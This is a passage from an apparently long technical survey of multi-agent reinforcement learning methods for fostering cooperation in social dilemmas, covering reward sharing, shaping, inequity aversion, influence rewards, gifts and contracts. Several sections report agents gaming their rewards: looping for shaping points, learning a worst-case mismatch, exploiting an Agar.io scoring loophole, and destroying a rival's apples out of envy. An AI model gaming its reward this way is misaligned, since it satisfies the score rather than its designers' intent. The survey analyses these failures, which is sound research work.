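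The amount of sharing needed also depended on the agents' starting point. Agents that knew the game but had never played with others learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than the estimated threshold, though more slowly. Agents that have already learned to act selfishly therefore appear to need more sharing before they cooperate.

In a third game, sharing rewards did not help. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, worth 1 point to the eater, or green ones, worth 2 points divided among everyone. Eating either kind made more of that kind grow. Green mushrooms were the better choice even for a selfish agent. It got only 0.4 points from each one it ate, but it also got a share when its co-players later ate the extra green mushrooms.

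Agents trained with all five players from the beginning missed this delayed benefit and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that started alone, with co-players added gradually, learned to eat green ones. A low group reward can thus come from poor learning instead of conflicting motives, in which case sharing rewards may not address the cause.

### Letting agents learn the weights

The methods above require a designer to set the weights, but *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets agents adjust them during training. Each agent controls how its reward is divided among the group and initially keeps nearly all of it. From time to time, an agent tries a small random change to the division for a random number of training steps. If its return gets worse during the trial, it moves its weights in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone. The total reward stays the same because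 agents can only redistribute the rewards the game gives them.

The rule aims to lower the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. Gemp and colleagues illustrate this with four drivers who each take 65 minutes when they split evenly between two routes. A new shortcut saves time for any one driver who switches, but when all four use it, each takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is then 80/65, or about 1.23. Selfish learners all ended up on the shortcut, while agents that adjusted their weights brought the ratio close to 1.

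The method also came close to the best possible total in the Coin Game, although in one run the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins and then cooperated again. In Cleanup, it raised both the group's reward and individual rewards above those of selfish agents. Agents trained on the group's total always split into three apple pickers and two cleaners, and the cleaners earned nothing in the game. Agents that learned their own weights took turns, and all five earned something.

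Willis and colleagues object that the method balances the group's reward against a preference for small transfers, so it can fall short of the highest total reward, as they note it did in the more complex games. It also does not help agents choose between equally good equilibria. These objections matter less to a designer who wants to improve on selfish learning and cannot calculate the thresholds in advance.

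### Is full sharing always best?

If one organisation controls every agent and wants the highest total reward, a simple argument favours setting λ to 1. Each agent then learns to maximise what the organisation wants, and it can't gain by free-riding because any loss to the group is also its own. On this view the thresholds don't matter, because full sharing exceeds all of them.

The argument is correct about incentives but doesn't account for how agents learn. Suppose six agents' scores fluctuate independently and by the same amount. Averaging the scores divides the effect of one agent's apple by six, but divides the fluctuations by only √6, or about 2.4. The agent then needs about six times as many games to learn that picking the apple was worthwhile. OpenAI raised team spirit gradually in Dota 2 to avoid this noise early in training.

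Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, tested partial sharing in Cleanup with six agents in three pairs. An agent's "credo" is the set of weights it puts on its own reward, its pair's average and the whole group's average. The weights add up to 1. Some of the results were:

| Own reward | Pair's average | Group's average | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
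| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |

Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on their own reward earned 33% more than agents that shared all their rewards. With full sharing, four agents typically cleaned the river and only two picked apples. The cleaners received so much from the pickers that they never learned to pick, although more pickers would have benefited everyone. The 0.2 weight led two of the cleaners to start picking, and the remaining two kept the river clean enough.

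Sharing within pairs worked almost as well, because two of the pairs each learned to send one member to clean. When agents put a weight of 0.4 on their own reward, only one pair divided the work properly. In a second pair, the agent that should have cleaned kept leaving to pick apples and relied on another pair's cleaner.

Radke and colleagues compared 21 sets of weights with eight runs each, and the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. But the five best settings formed a pattern. Four put a high weight on the pair, and the fifth combined a little self-interest with a high weight on the group. When Willis and colleagues trained agents that had not already learned to act selfishly, they also got their best results in Harvest and Cleanup at the estimated threshold instead of with full sharing. Both papers suggest that the reason is clearer credit for each agent's own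 actions, though neither separates this from other effects of changing the weights.

The evidence supports partial sharing for agents that learn independently from their own rewards. A training method that could work out each agent's contribution to the total reward might remove the advantage of partial sharing. The incentive argument for full sharing would then apply again, at least while all agents in the game belong to the same group.

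### Selfish outsiders

Agents trained to value one another's rewards may later meet agents trained to value only their own. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma above, reliable mutual cooperation requires a weight of at least 2/3 on the other agent's reward, but any weight above 1/4 already makes an agent prefer to cooperate with a defector. An agent that cooperates reliably with its copies therefore also cooperates with a selfish agent, and earns 0 while the selfish agent earns 5.

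Willis and colleagues found the same weakness in Harvest when they mixed agents trained at the threshold with agents trained selfishly. The cooperators left some apples to regrow, while the defectors often took the last one in a patch. The total reward always rose with more cooperators, but an agent earned more by defecting no matter how many others cooperated.

A binding agreement to share actual rewards would offset some of this advantage, since a defector that had signed it would have to give some of its reward to the others. A reward weight used only in training gives no such protection. But selfish agents would first have to sign the agreement, and Willis and colleagues point out that in some games a player who expects the others to cooperate anyway has no reason to.

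### Uneven and uncertain sharing

Agents in the same group don't all have to place the same weight on others' rewards. Psychologists call the weight a person gives others' outcomes relative to their own "social value orientation". In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents different orientations. Gemp and colleagues report that these mixed populations achieved higher fitness than uniform ones in evolutionary training, while Willis and colleagues cite some evidence that their payoffs were more equal.

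Also in 2020, Bowen Baker studied how reciprocity and teams can emerge when the sharing weights are random and agents are uncertain about them. This uncertainty could plausibly remedy the weakness against outsiders, because an agent that does not know whether its partner puts weight on its reward has a reason to watch what the partner does.

Sharing rewards within teams can also affect how agents treat outsiders. Radke and colleagues put 25 agents into five teams and paired them at random for rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 5. The researchers calculated that agents valuing only their team's average reward had an incentive to defect, since a partner was a teammate only a fifth of the time. The agents still learned to cooperate with teammates, and almost all of them cooperated with outsiders too. The researchers suspect that rewarding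 encounters with teammates encouraged cooperation in general. In Pong, agents failed to cooperate although they had an incentive to, so agents can learn to cooperate below the calculated threshold or fail to cooperate above it.

Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in social networks and rewarded them for the success of particular neighbours. Some agents valued all their direct neighbours, while others valued only those with whom they formed a triangle, or those on the shortest path to the agent that linked the most others. These preferences changed how often agents attacked each other in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Cleanup. The study aimed to describe these differences and does not identify a best pattern of sharing.

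### When individual and group interests conflict

Rewards can differ greatly between agents even when the group's total is high. Radke and colleagues measured equality after rewards were shared, so a cleaner that picked no apples still counted as well rewarded. Measuring equality this way makes sense if the rewards are only a training signal for agents with one owner. If each agent works for a different person, the cleaner's owner receives nothing.

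Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, address this by changing the training updates. Each agent calculates two gradients, which are the directions in which to adjust its policy to raise its own return and the group's average return. The method, FCGrad, then works as follows:

1. If the two gradients do not conflict, the agent follows a weighted sum of them, with weight β on the group's. This has the same effect as training with a team spirit of β.
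2. If they conflict, so that following one would reduce the other return, the agent compares the two returns. It takes the gradient for whichever is lower and removes the part that would harm the other.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the agent's own gradient is (2, 1) while the group's is (−1, 1). The gradients conflict because their dot product is negative (−2 + 1 = −1). If the agent earns less than the group average, FCGrad changes its own gradient to (1.5, 1.5). A very small step in this direction still raises the agent's return and leaves the group's unchanged.

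Kim and Sycara tested the method with four agents in Cleanup and Harvest, placing two of them closer to the apples, and in a version of the Coin Game where 15 of every 16 coins belonged to one player. They measured inequality in the game's own rewards with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same:

| Training method | Coin Game | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
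| Own reward only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Cleanup, FCGrad matched the average reward of agents trained on the group reward alone, and its worst-off agent did better than under any other method tested. But the simple weighted sum alone achieved most of the reduction in inequality in Cleanup and the Coin Game. FCGrad's special treatment of conflicts made a clearer difference in Harvest. Each result is an average of only four training runs.

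An earlier technique, altruistic gradient adjustment, steers agents towards stable high points of the group's reward without accounting for fairness. Agents trained with it failed to learn Cleanup in these tests.

Kim and Sycara prove that a sufficiently small FCGrad update never lowers the agent's own return or the group's. But the proof covers one agent's update, and in training all the agents update at once. A co-player's update protects that co-player's return and the group's average, but it can still reduce another agent's return. Kim and Sycara also prove that the individual and group returns converge if conflicts keep recurring, a condition they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

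The method also needs an update direction that improves either the individual or the group objective without worsening the other. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has no such direction, because a policy can only become more or less likely to cooperate. The individual gradient points towards defection and the group gradient points in the opposite direction, so removing the conflict leaves an update of zero. The agent learns nothing until the designer decides how much the other player's reward should count.

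## Reward terms added to the game's own score

Besides sharing rewards between agents, a designer can add other terms, such as points for reaching a useful position, a penalty for earning more than the other agents, or a bonus for influencing their actions. Some of these terms speed up learning without changing the game's Nash equilibria. Others change the equilibria, which can remove a social dilemma but can also give agents a reason to play badly.

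### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Added rewards can mislead even a single agent. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward while it learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and it rode in a loop to collect the extra reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s of the game a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses how promising the state is. For each move from s to a new state s′, the agent receives an extra

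F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by entering a promising state and pays by leaving it, so riding in a loop no longer earns anything. Over three moves, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel. As play continues, the exponent on γ grows, so the term for the latest state shrinks towards zero. If the game ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's choices cannot affect it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the problem, other kinds of added reward may lead the agent to a worse policy.

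Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several learners. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by the same amount whatever policy it uses, so its best response does not change. An equilibrium is a set of best responses, so the shaped game has the same equilibria however many agents receive shaping.

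Potential-based shaping therefore cannot remove a social dilemma. Suppose a designer of a repeated prisoner's dilemma assigns a potential of 3 to the state in which both players have just cooperated, and 0 to every other state. With γ = 0.9, reaching joint cooperation earns a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Each further round of joint cooperation then brings a penalty of 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, and the discounted sum of these penalties is also 2.7. A player who instead defects in the next round loses 3, which is also 2.7 after discounting. The bonus is cancelled in both cases, so the incentive to defect is unchanged.

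The shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Adding it to a Q-learner has the same effect on the learner's choices as raising its starting estimates by Φ(s) in each state, and Devlin and Kudenko proved that this also holds with several learners. The Q-learners that moved from constant defection to cooperation showed that starting estimates matter a great deal when a game has several equilibria.

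Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game for two Q-learners. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions, and the reward is 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky route and match 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured matching, they did so 100% of the time. With a potential that favoured mismatching, they never did so. They took the safe route instead of learning to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium.

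Many designers use shaping rewards that lack this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that can change the best policy. OpenAI's reward for gold in Dota 2 was also of this kind, since a hero never lost the points later.

### Envy and guilt

To remove a social dilemma, an added term has to change the equilibria. Hughes and colleagues used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain why people often reject unequal outcomes. In a game with N players, player i receives

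u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players j. The term with α penalises a player for earning less than others, which economists call disadvantageous inequity aversion and Hughes and colleagues liken to envy. The term with β penalises it for earning more, which they call advantageous inequity aversion and liken to guilt.

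In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the row player's rewards become:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −5α |
| **Defect** | 5 − 5β | 1 |

With β above 0.4, guilt makes cooperation the better response to a cooperator. Defection is still the better response to a defector, and envy makes cooperating with a defector even worse. The formula thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, in which fear is still a reason to defect but greed no longer is. If β is 0.5 and α is 0, cooperation is the better choice when the co-player cooperates more than two thirds of the time. Raising α to 1 increases that threshold to about 92%.

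Envy can be more useful in games where players can punish each other. In Hughes and colleagues' versions of Harvest and Cleanup, a player who fires the beam at another loses 1 point, and the target is fined 50. Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. At that α, with five players, each point by which a rival is ahead lowers an envious agent's reward by 1.25 points, so the agent soon gains by giving up a point to fine the rival.

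Players in these games rarely earn rewards at the same moment, so comparing rewards step by step would make any player who had just picked an apple seem better off than the others. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals in which rewards count for less as they get older, and let the agents see everyone's totals.

Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents earned far more than selfish ones, and two of the five regularly cleaned the river. Cleaning relieves guilt quickly because it produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, since an agent fined for picking apples doesn't learn to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly and envy much more. A single envious agent among five was enough to stop the others from stripping the orchard. It fined them as they overharvested, long before they would have learned to stop from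 the shortage of apples.

Delaying the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest eliminated the benefit of inequity aversion. This suggests that the penalties work partly by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

Each term also had a drawback. The envious agents in Harvest lost much of the group's earnings to fines. Guilty agents avoided this waste, but selfish co-players could exploit them, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

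### Rewarding influence over others

Inequity aversion requires agents to see one another's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding agents for influencing what others do. An agent's training reward is a weighted sum of its reward from the game and an influence reward, which the program calculates as follows:

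1. It takes the probabilities with which a co-player will choose each action, given what the agent has just done.
2. It asks what those probabilities would have been if the agent had acted differently, and averages them over the agent's possible actions.
3. It measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and adds up the gaps for all co-players.

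Suppose a co-player turns left half the time on average, but 90% of the time when the agent has turned left. Turning left then earns the agent an influence reward of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the co-player ignores the agent, the reward is zero.

The calculation does not distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others without cooperating. For example, an agent that chased its rivals out of the orchard would change their behaviour a great deal. But in the researchers' tests, the influence was mostly useful. In one Cleanup group, an agent learned to move only when going after an apple. Other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their view.

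The researchers also let agents send each other symbols and rewarded them for messages that changed what the listeners did. They argue that this is safer because the listeners' actions are trained only on the game's reward, so they have no reason to respond to useless messages. In support, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. A liar would have lost its influence because the agents met repeatedly, but it might keep that influence in a single meeting.

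In the first two versions, the program needed access to the co-players' policies. In a third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used its own predictions to estimate its influence. The total rewards for groups of five were:

| Training reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
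| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version beat selfish training, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The figures also use the best settings the researchers found for each method, with five runs per setting, so a version might bring a smaller gain in a new game.

### Combining altruism and fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined reward sharing with a preference for equality. For two players whose returns are positive, the formula is

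u = (w × R_own^k + (1 − w) × R_other^k)^(1/k)

where R_own and R_other are the rewards each player collects over the rest of the game. Using future rewards lets an agent judge an action by what it leads to, while inequity aversion reacts to rewards the players have already received. The weight w sets how selfish the agent is, and the exponent k sets how much it tolerates inequality. At k = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, as in fixed reward sharing. Lower values of k penalise unequal outcomes.

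In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used w = 0.3 and k = 0.2, which gave a co-player's reward more than twice the weight of the agent's own. If both players earn 5, the combined reward is 5. If the agent earns 10 and its co-player earns nothing, the combined reward is 0.02, compared with 3 at k = 1.

The exponent also protects the agent from exploitation. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma with w = 0.3 and k = 0.2, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 to the agent and defecting against one is worth 0.01, so it cooperates. But cooperating with a defector is worth 0.84 and defecting against one is worth 1, so it defects. With k = 1, cooperating with a defector would be worth 3.5, and the agent would cooperate.

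Wei and colleagues compared their method with three others in a two-player Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. These are the averages over ten runs, with both equality measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 |
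| Group average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 |

Agents trained on the group average cleaned almost as often in total as those trained with altruism and fairness, but one agent did all the cleaning. They earned 0.64 points for each use of the cleaning beam, compared with 1.03 when both agents cleaned. With a beam that always worked, both agents cleaned in only six of the ten runs with altruism and fairness, perhaps because one agent could then clean enough alone.

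In further tests, lowering w made the agents clean more, although rewards became very unequal when w was extremely low. Lowering k made rewards and cleaning more equal but hardly changed the total amount of cleaning.

In two-player Harvest, the new method earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for the group average, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. This is weaker evidence because it comes from one random seed. The researchers also describe searching for good values of w and k but describe no similar search for inequity aversion, which had worked well with other settings and larger groups. Their agents rarely punished free riders, so it is unclear how they would do in a group with selfish members.

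### Training on altered payoffs

A designer can also change the rewards temporarily. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many versions of a game with altered rewards, tested the resulting policies in the game with its true rewards, and continued training the best ones there.

They used a harsher stag hunt than the one described earlier. Two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 1 each. A hare hunter whose partner hunts stag earns 3, while the partner suffers a loss. The larger the loss, the surer a hunter has to be of its partner before stag is the better choice. Tang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that ordinary policy-gradient training from a random start will lead both agents to hunt stag. For three sizes of loss, it works out as:

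| Reward for hunting stag alone | How often the partner must hunt stag | Highest chance of learning to hunt stag |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 86% | 27% |
| −20 | 95% | 9% |
| −100 | 99% | 2% |

With randomised rewards, the program draws all four payoffs between −1 and 1 and trains a new pair of agents on each set. Many of these altered games make stag much easier to learn. Tang and colleagues proved that after N draws, the chance that at least one pair hunts stag is at least 1 − 0.6^N, whatever the true loss is. Ten draws therefore give at least a 99.4% chance, compared with at most about 18% for ten ordinary attempts with a loss of 100.

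The agents can keep hunting stag when the true rewards return because both hunting stag is an equilibrium of the true game. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, an altered payoff could teach agents to cooperate, but further training on the true payoffs would teach them to defect again. Reward randomisation, like potential-based shaping, can help agents find a good equilibrium only if the true game already has one.

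The method also worked in longer games. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a small grid earn 5 each for catching a monster together and 2 for an apple, but lose 2 for meeting the monster alone. When the apple reward and the penalty were removed, agents learned to wait together in one square for the monster. After more training on the true rewards, they learned to meet first and then walk towards the monster, which was faster. Six other training methods found worse strategies.

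The largest improvement came in Agar.io, an online game where players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In a version where players earned points for what they ate but lost none when a rival ate them, ordinary training of many agents in parallel reached a reward of 3.3. The best altered rewards, which gave nothing for eating the other player, raised this to 6.0, and further training on the original rewards raised it to 8.9.

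Part of this gain probably came from a loophole in the game's scoring. The agents learned to hunt together, but they also took turns letting each other eat part of their cells. Because only the eater's score changed, they could earn points repeatedly by passing the same mass back and forth. In a version that penalised losing mass, the method still raised reward, but only from 3.8 to 4.3.

### Tuning shaping weights on match results

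A designer can let a program adjust the weights on added rewards according to how often the agents win, instead of choosing them by hand. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) did this with a physically simulated game of two-against-two football. Matches lasted up to 45 seconds and ended at the first goal. The agents were rewarded for scoring and penalised for conceding. They also received shaping rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the opponents' goal, but none for passing.

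The researchers trained 32 agents together and drew the four players for each match at random. When an agent's expected win rate against another selected agent fell below 47%, it copied that agent's network and some of its settings, including its reward weights, and the program then changed the settings slightly. Weights therefore had to produce wins, not merely a high shaped score, to spread through the population.

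The weight on moving towards the ball soon fell relative to the other weights. The penalty for conceding also fell at first, then rose late in training, as the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. Over the same period, teammates went from crowding around the ball to spreading out, and passes of more than ten metres became as common as interceptions over that distance.

To test whether the agents would pass when it was clearly useful, Liu and colleagues gave one of them the ball, placed both opponents in front of it and put its teammate to one side. Over 100 trials for each position, they counted:

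| Training steps | Teammate's position | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

This is good evidence that rivalry between teams can produce cooperation within them, even when the shaping rewards are individual. The shaping rewards helped agents learn faster, but it is less clear how much the automatic tuning contributed, because the main comparisons did not include agents trained with fixed shaping weights.

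### When agents exploit the added terms

The agents that rode a bicycle in loops or kept touching the ball in Rocket League earned a high shaped score without doing what the designer wanted. Devlin and Kudenko produced a similar failure on purpose in their matching game. They gave one set of agents 10 points for taking the risky route and another 30 for mismatching, without the payback that potential-based shaping requires. The rewards were then:

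| Outcome | Game's own reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky route, actions match | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Safe route | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Risky route, actions don't match | −10 | 40 | 30 |

The agents learned to mismatch, the worst outcome in the real game. A chart of their total reward would show successful learning, with the score rising to 30, even though the game's own reward fell to −10. Designers should therefore train agents on the total reward but judge them on the game's own reward.

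Envy also made agents destructive when Hughes and colleagues put two players in separate rooms and gave one of them twice as many apples. The poorer player could press a button to remove the richer one's remaining apples, but gained none itself. Envious agents pressed the button, and selfish agents did not. A designer could not detect this harm from the envious agents' own scores and would have to check the other player's score as well.

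A group's total reward can hide the cause of a poor result. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues compared the number of apples the envious agents ate with the group's reward after fines. The agents had learned to preserve the orchard, and the fines accounted for the missing reward. Without the apple count, the designer might have concluded that envy did little to prevent overharvesting.

When agents compete, even the game's own score depends on who they play. If both football teams become worse at defending, they may score more goals without having improved. Liu and colleagues therefore measured goal difference against three fixed teams from earlier training. As in rock-paper-scissors, each of these teams tended to do well against one of the others and badly against the third, so a new team could not get a good result by exploiting just one style of play.

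The group's unshaped total can also be misleading in a social dilemma. Jaques and colleagues found that some Harvest groups scored very highly because one agent had never learned to pick apples, which left more for the rest. They excluded these runs from their main results. When they also multiplied each group's reward by a measure of how equally its members had earned it, the agents trained to influence others still did best.

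## Rewards and penalties that agents give each other

Agents can also change each other's rewards during play. For example, an agent might reward another for cleaning the river in Cleanup, or penalize it for taking the last apple in a Harvest patch. The designer no longer has to fix how much each agent values the others' rewards, but still has to decide whose reward is reduced to supply the one given, whether agents may refuse it, and what happens when an agent breaks a promise.

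### Gifts

The simplest design adds an action that lets each agent give reward to others. Lupu and Precup (2020) tested this with ten agents in Harvest in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A gift was worth 1 point, split equally among the agents within range. In one version, the point came out of the giver's own reward. In two others, it came from a separate budget of either 40 points per game or 1 point for every two apples collected.

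Without gifts, the agents stripped the orchard between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training. They recovered by learning to remove one another with a beam, which left fewer agents picking apples. The same collapse happened when agents could give gifts without losing any reward themselves. When each gift reduced the giver's own reward, the agents avoided the collapse and reached their best performance almost 2,000 episodes sooner.

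Early use of the beam that removes other agents was probably a more important reason than generosity. At the start of training the agents acted mostly at random, so they often gave gifts by accident, which lost them points whenever others were in range. Removing the agents in front of them prevented these losses, so they learned to aim the beam before the orchard was in danger. Lupu and Precup believe gifts also encouraged some restraint, because agents trained with gifts that took points from the giver picked apples more sustainably for a while, even with both beams switched off. But in every version the agents eventually almost stopped giving gifts.

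Theory predicts that costly gifts will fade in a one-shot game. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, point out that an agent always earns more by making the same move without the gift. They prove that gifts therefore leave the game's equilibria in fixed choices unchanged. Gifts can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. In the researchers' stag hunt, two stag hunters earn 2 each, a player who forages alone earns 1, and a lone stag hunter loses points. With gifts of 10 points available, the share of 1,024 runs that ended with both players hunting stag changed as follows:

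| Reward for hunting stag alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0% | 19.0% |

The improvement more likely comes from the way gifts disturb early learning than from gifts reducing the risk of hunting, which is Wang and colleagues' explanation. In a one-shot game, a gift cannot depend on what the recipient chooses, so it adds the same amount to the recipient's payoff whether it hunts or forages. Even with gifts, about four runs in five failed to reach the better equilibrium.

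*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) replaces the separate gift action with a rule that divides everything an agent earns, as D3C does. Unlike D3C, it bases the shares on a learned measure of the agent's relationship with each co-player.

### Learning what to pay for

Agents find it hard to learn when to give because the giver pays immediately, while the recipient changes its behaviour only after further training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, had the giver calculate how its payments affect the recipient's learning. Besides its policy, each agent has an incentive function, a separate network that observes the other agents' actions and sets a payment for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

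1. The agents play an episode and pay each other.
2. Each recipient updates its policy to earn more from the game and the payments combined.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver calculates how its own game reward in the second episode would have changed if it had paid differently in the first, and adjusts its incentive function.

The last step uses the chain rule. If η is the payment and θ is a number that determines the recipient's policy, then

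effect of η on the giver's return = (effect of η on θ) × (effect of θ on the giver's return)

The first factor comes from the recipient's update and the second from the new episode. Suppose that giving the recipient one more point for cleaning raises its chance of cleaning by 0.01, and that cleaning is worth 20 points to the giver. The extra point then raises the giver's return by 0.2, before subtracting what the giver gives up to provide it. Other learning rules also anticipate a rival's update, but they influence it through the agent's moves in the game.

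In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so a transfer of just over 2 from the other agent makes cooperating the better choice. A giver that also cooperates gains 3 from the recipient's cooperation, which is more than it gives away. Yang and colleagues prove that two of their agents converge to mutual cooperation in a similar prisoner's dilemma.

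However, the proof does not deduct the rewards an agent gives from its own reward, and neither did the experiment in that game. In Cleanup, the incentive function deducted only a ten-thousandth of what it gave. Giving rewards therefore mostly added reward for training instead of moving it from one agent to another. The researchers found that too large a deduction drove the rewards given to zero before the agents had learned what giving them could achieve.

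They also tested the method in Escape Room, where an agent earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. The best possible total is 9 with two players, and 8 with three players when two must pull the lever. Over 20 runs, agents using the method came close to both totals. Ordinary selfish learners ended with a negative total. Agents with standard gift actions sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

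In Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward was nearly as high as that of a single controller trained on their joint reward, and higher than that of agents trained with guilt.

The apple picker sometimes rewarded the wrong behavior. During training, the researchers periodically paired it with scripted partners. Up to episode 35,000, it gave them more reward for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses, probably because its usual partner had stopped missing. A partner that was still learning could exploit this by firing the beam without cleaning anything.

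### Contracts

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents agree on payments before the game begins. One agent proposes a contract that specifies who pays whom after which actions. The others accept or refuse, and a single refusal cancels it. If all accept, the agents can still take any action, and the environment makes the agreed payments automatically.

Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes a defector pay t points to its co-player. If both defect, the payments cancel. The row player's reward comes first:

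| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **Defect** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns 5 − t and cooperating earns 3, so the payment t must be above 2 to deter defection. If the other agent defects, cooperating earns t and defecting earns 1, so t must be above 1. A payment of more than 2 therefore makes cooperating the better choice in both cases. The second case depends on the victim receiving the payment. If the contract instead charged t only for defecting on a cooperator and destroyed the money, cooperating with a defector would still earn 0, and mutual defection would remain an equilibrium.

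Selfish agents have a reason to sign this contract, since they earn 3 each with it and 1 each without it. Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result. With suitable contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one in which no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. The theorem has three main conditions:

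- All agents observe the full state of the game.
- Contracts can attach large enough transfers to any combination of state and actions.
- Only one agent proposes contracts.

If several agents can make proposals, one may use its own proposal to get a better deal from the next, and the agents' total reward can fall short of the maximum.

The proposer can also keep nearly all the gains. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player earns 1 by refusing and 3 by cooperating under the contract, so it will still sign if the contract transfers almost 2 points to the proposer. The proposer ends up with nearly 5 and the other player with just over 1. A limit on transfers would make the division fairer but could rule out a contract that the group needs.

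In their experiments, the researchers wrote the rule for transferring points in each game and let the agents choose the amount. In Cleanup, agents could receive up to 0.2 points from the others for each piece of waste they removed. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby transferred up to 10 points to the other agents.

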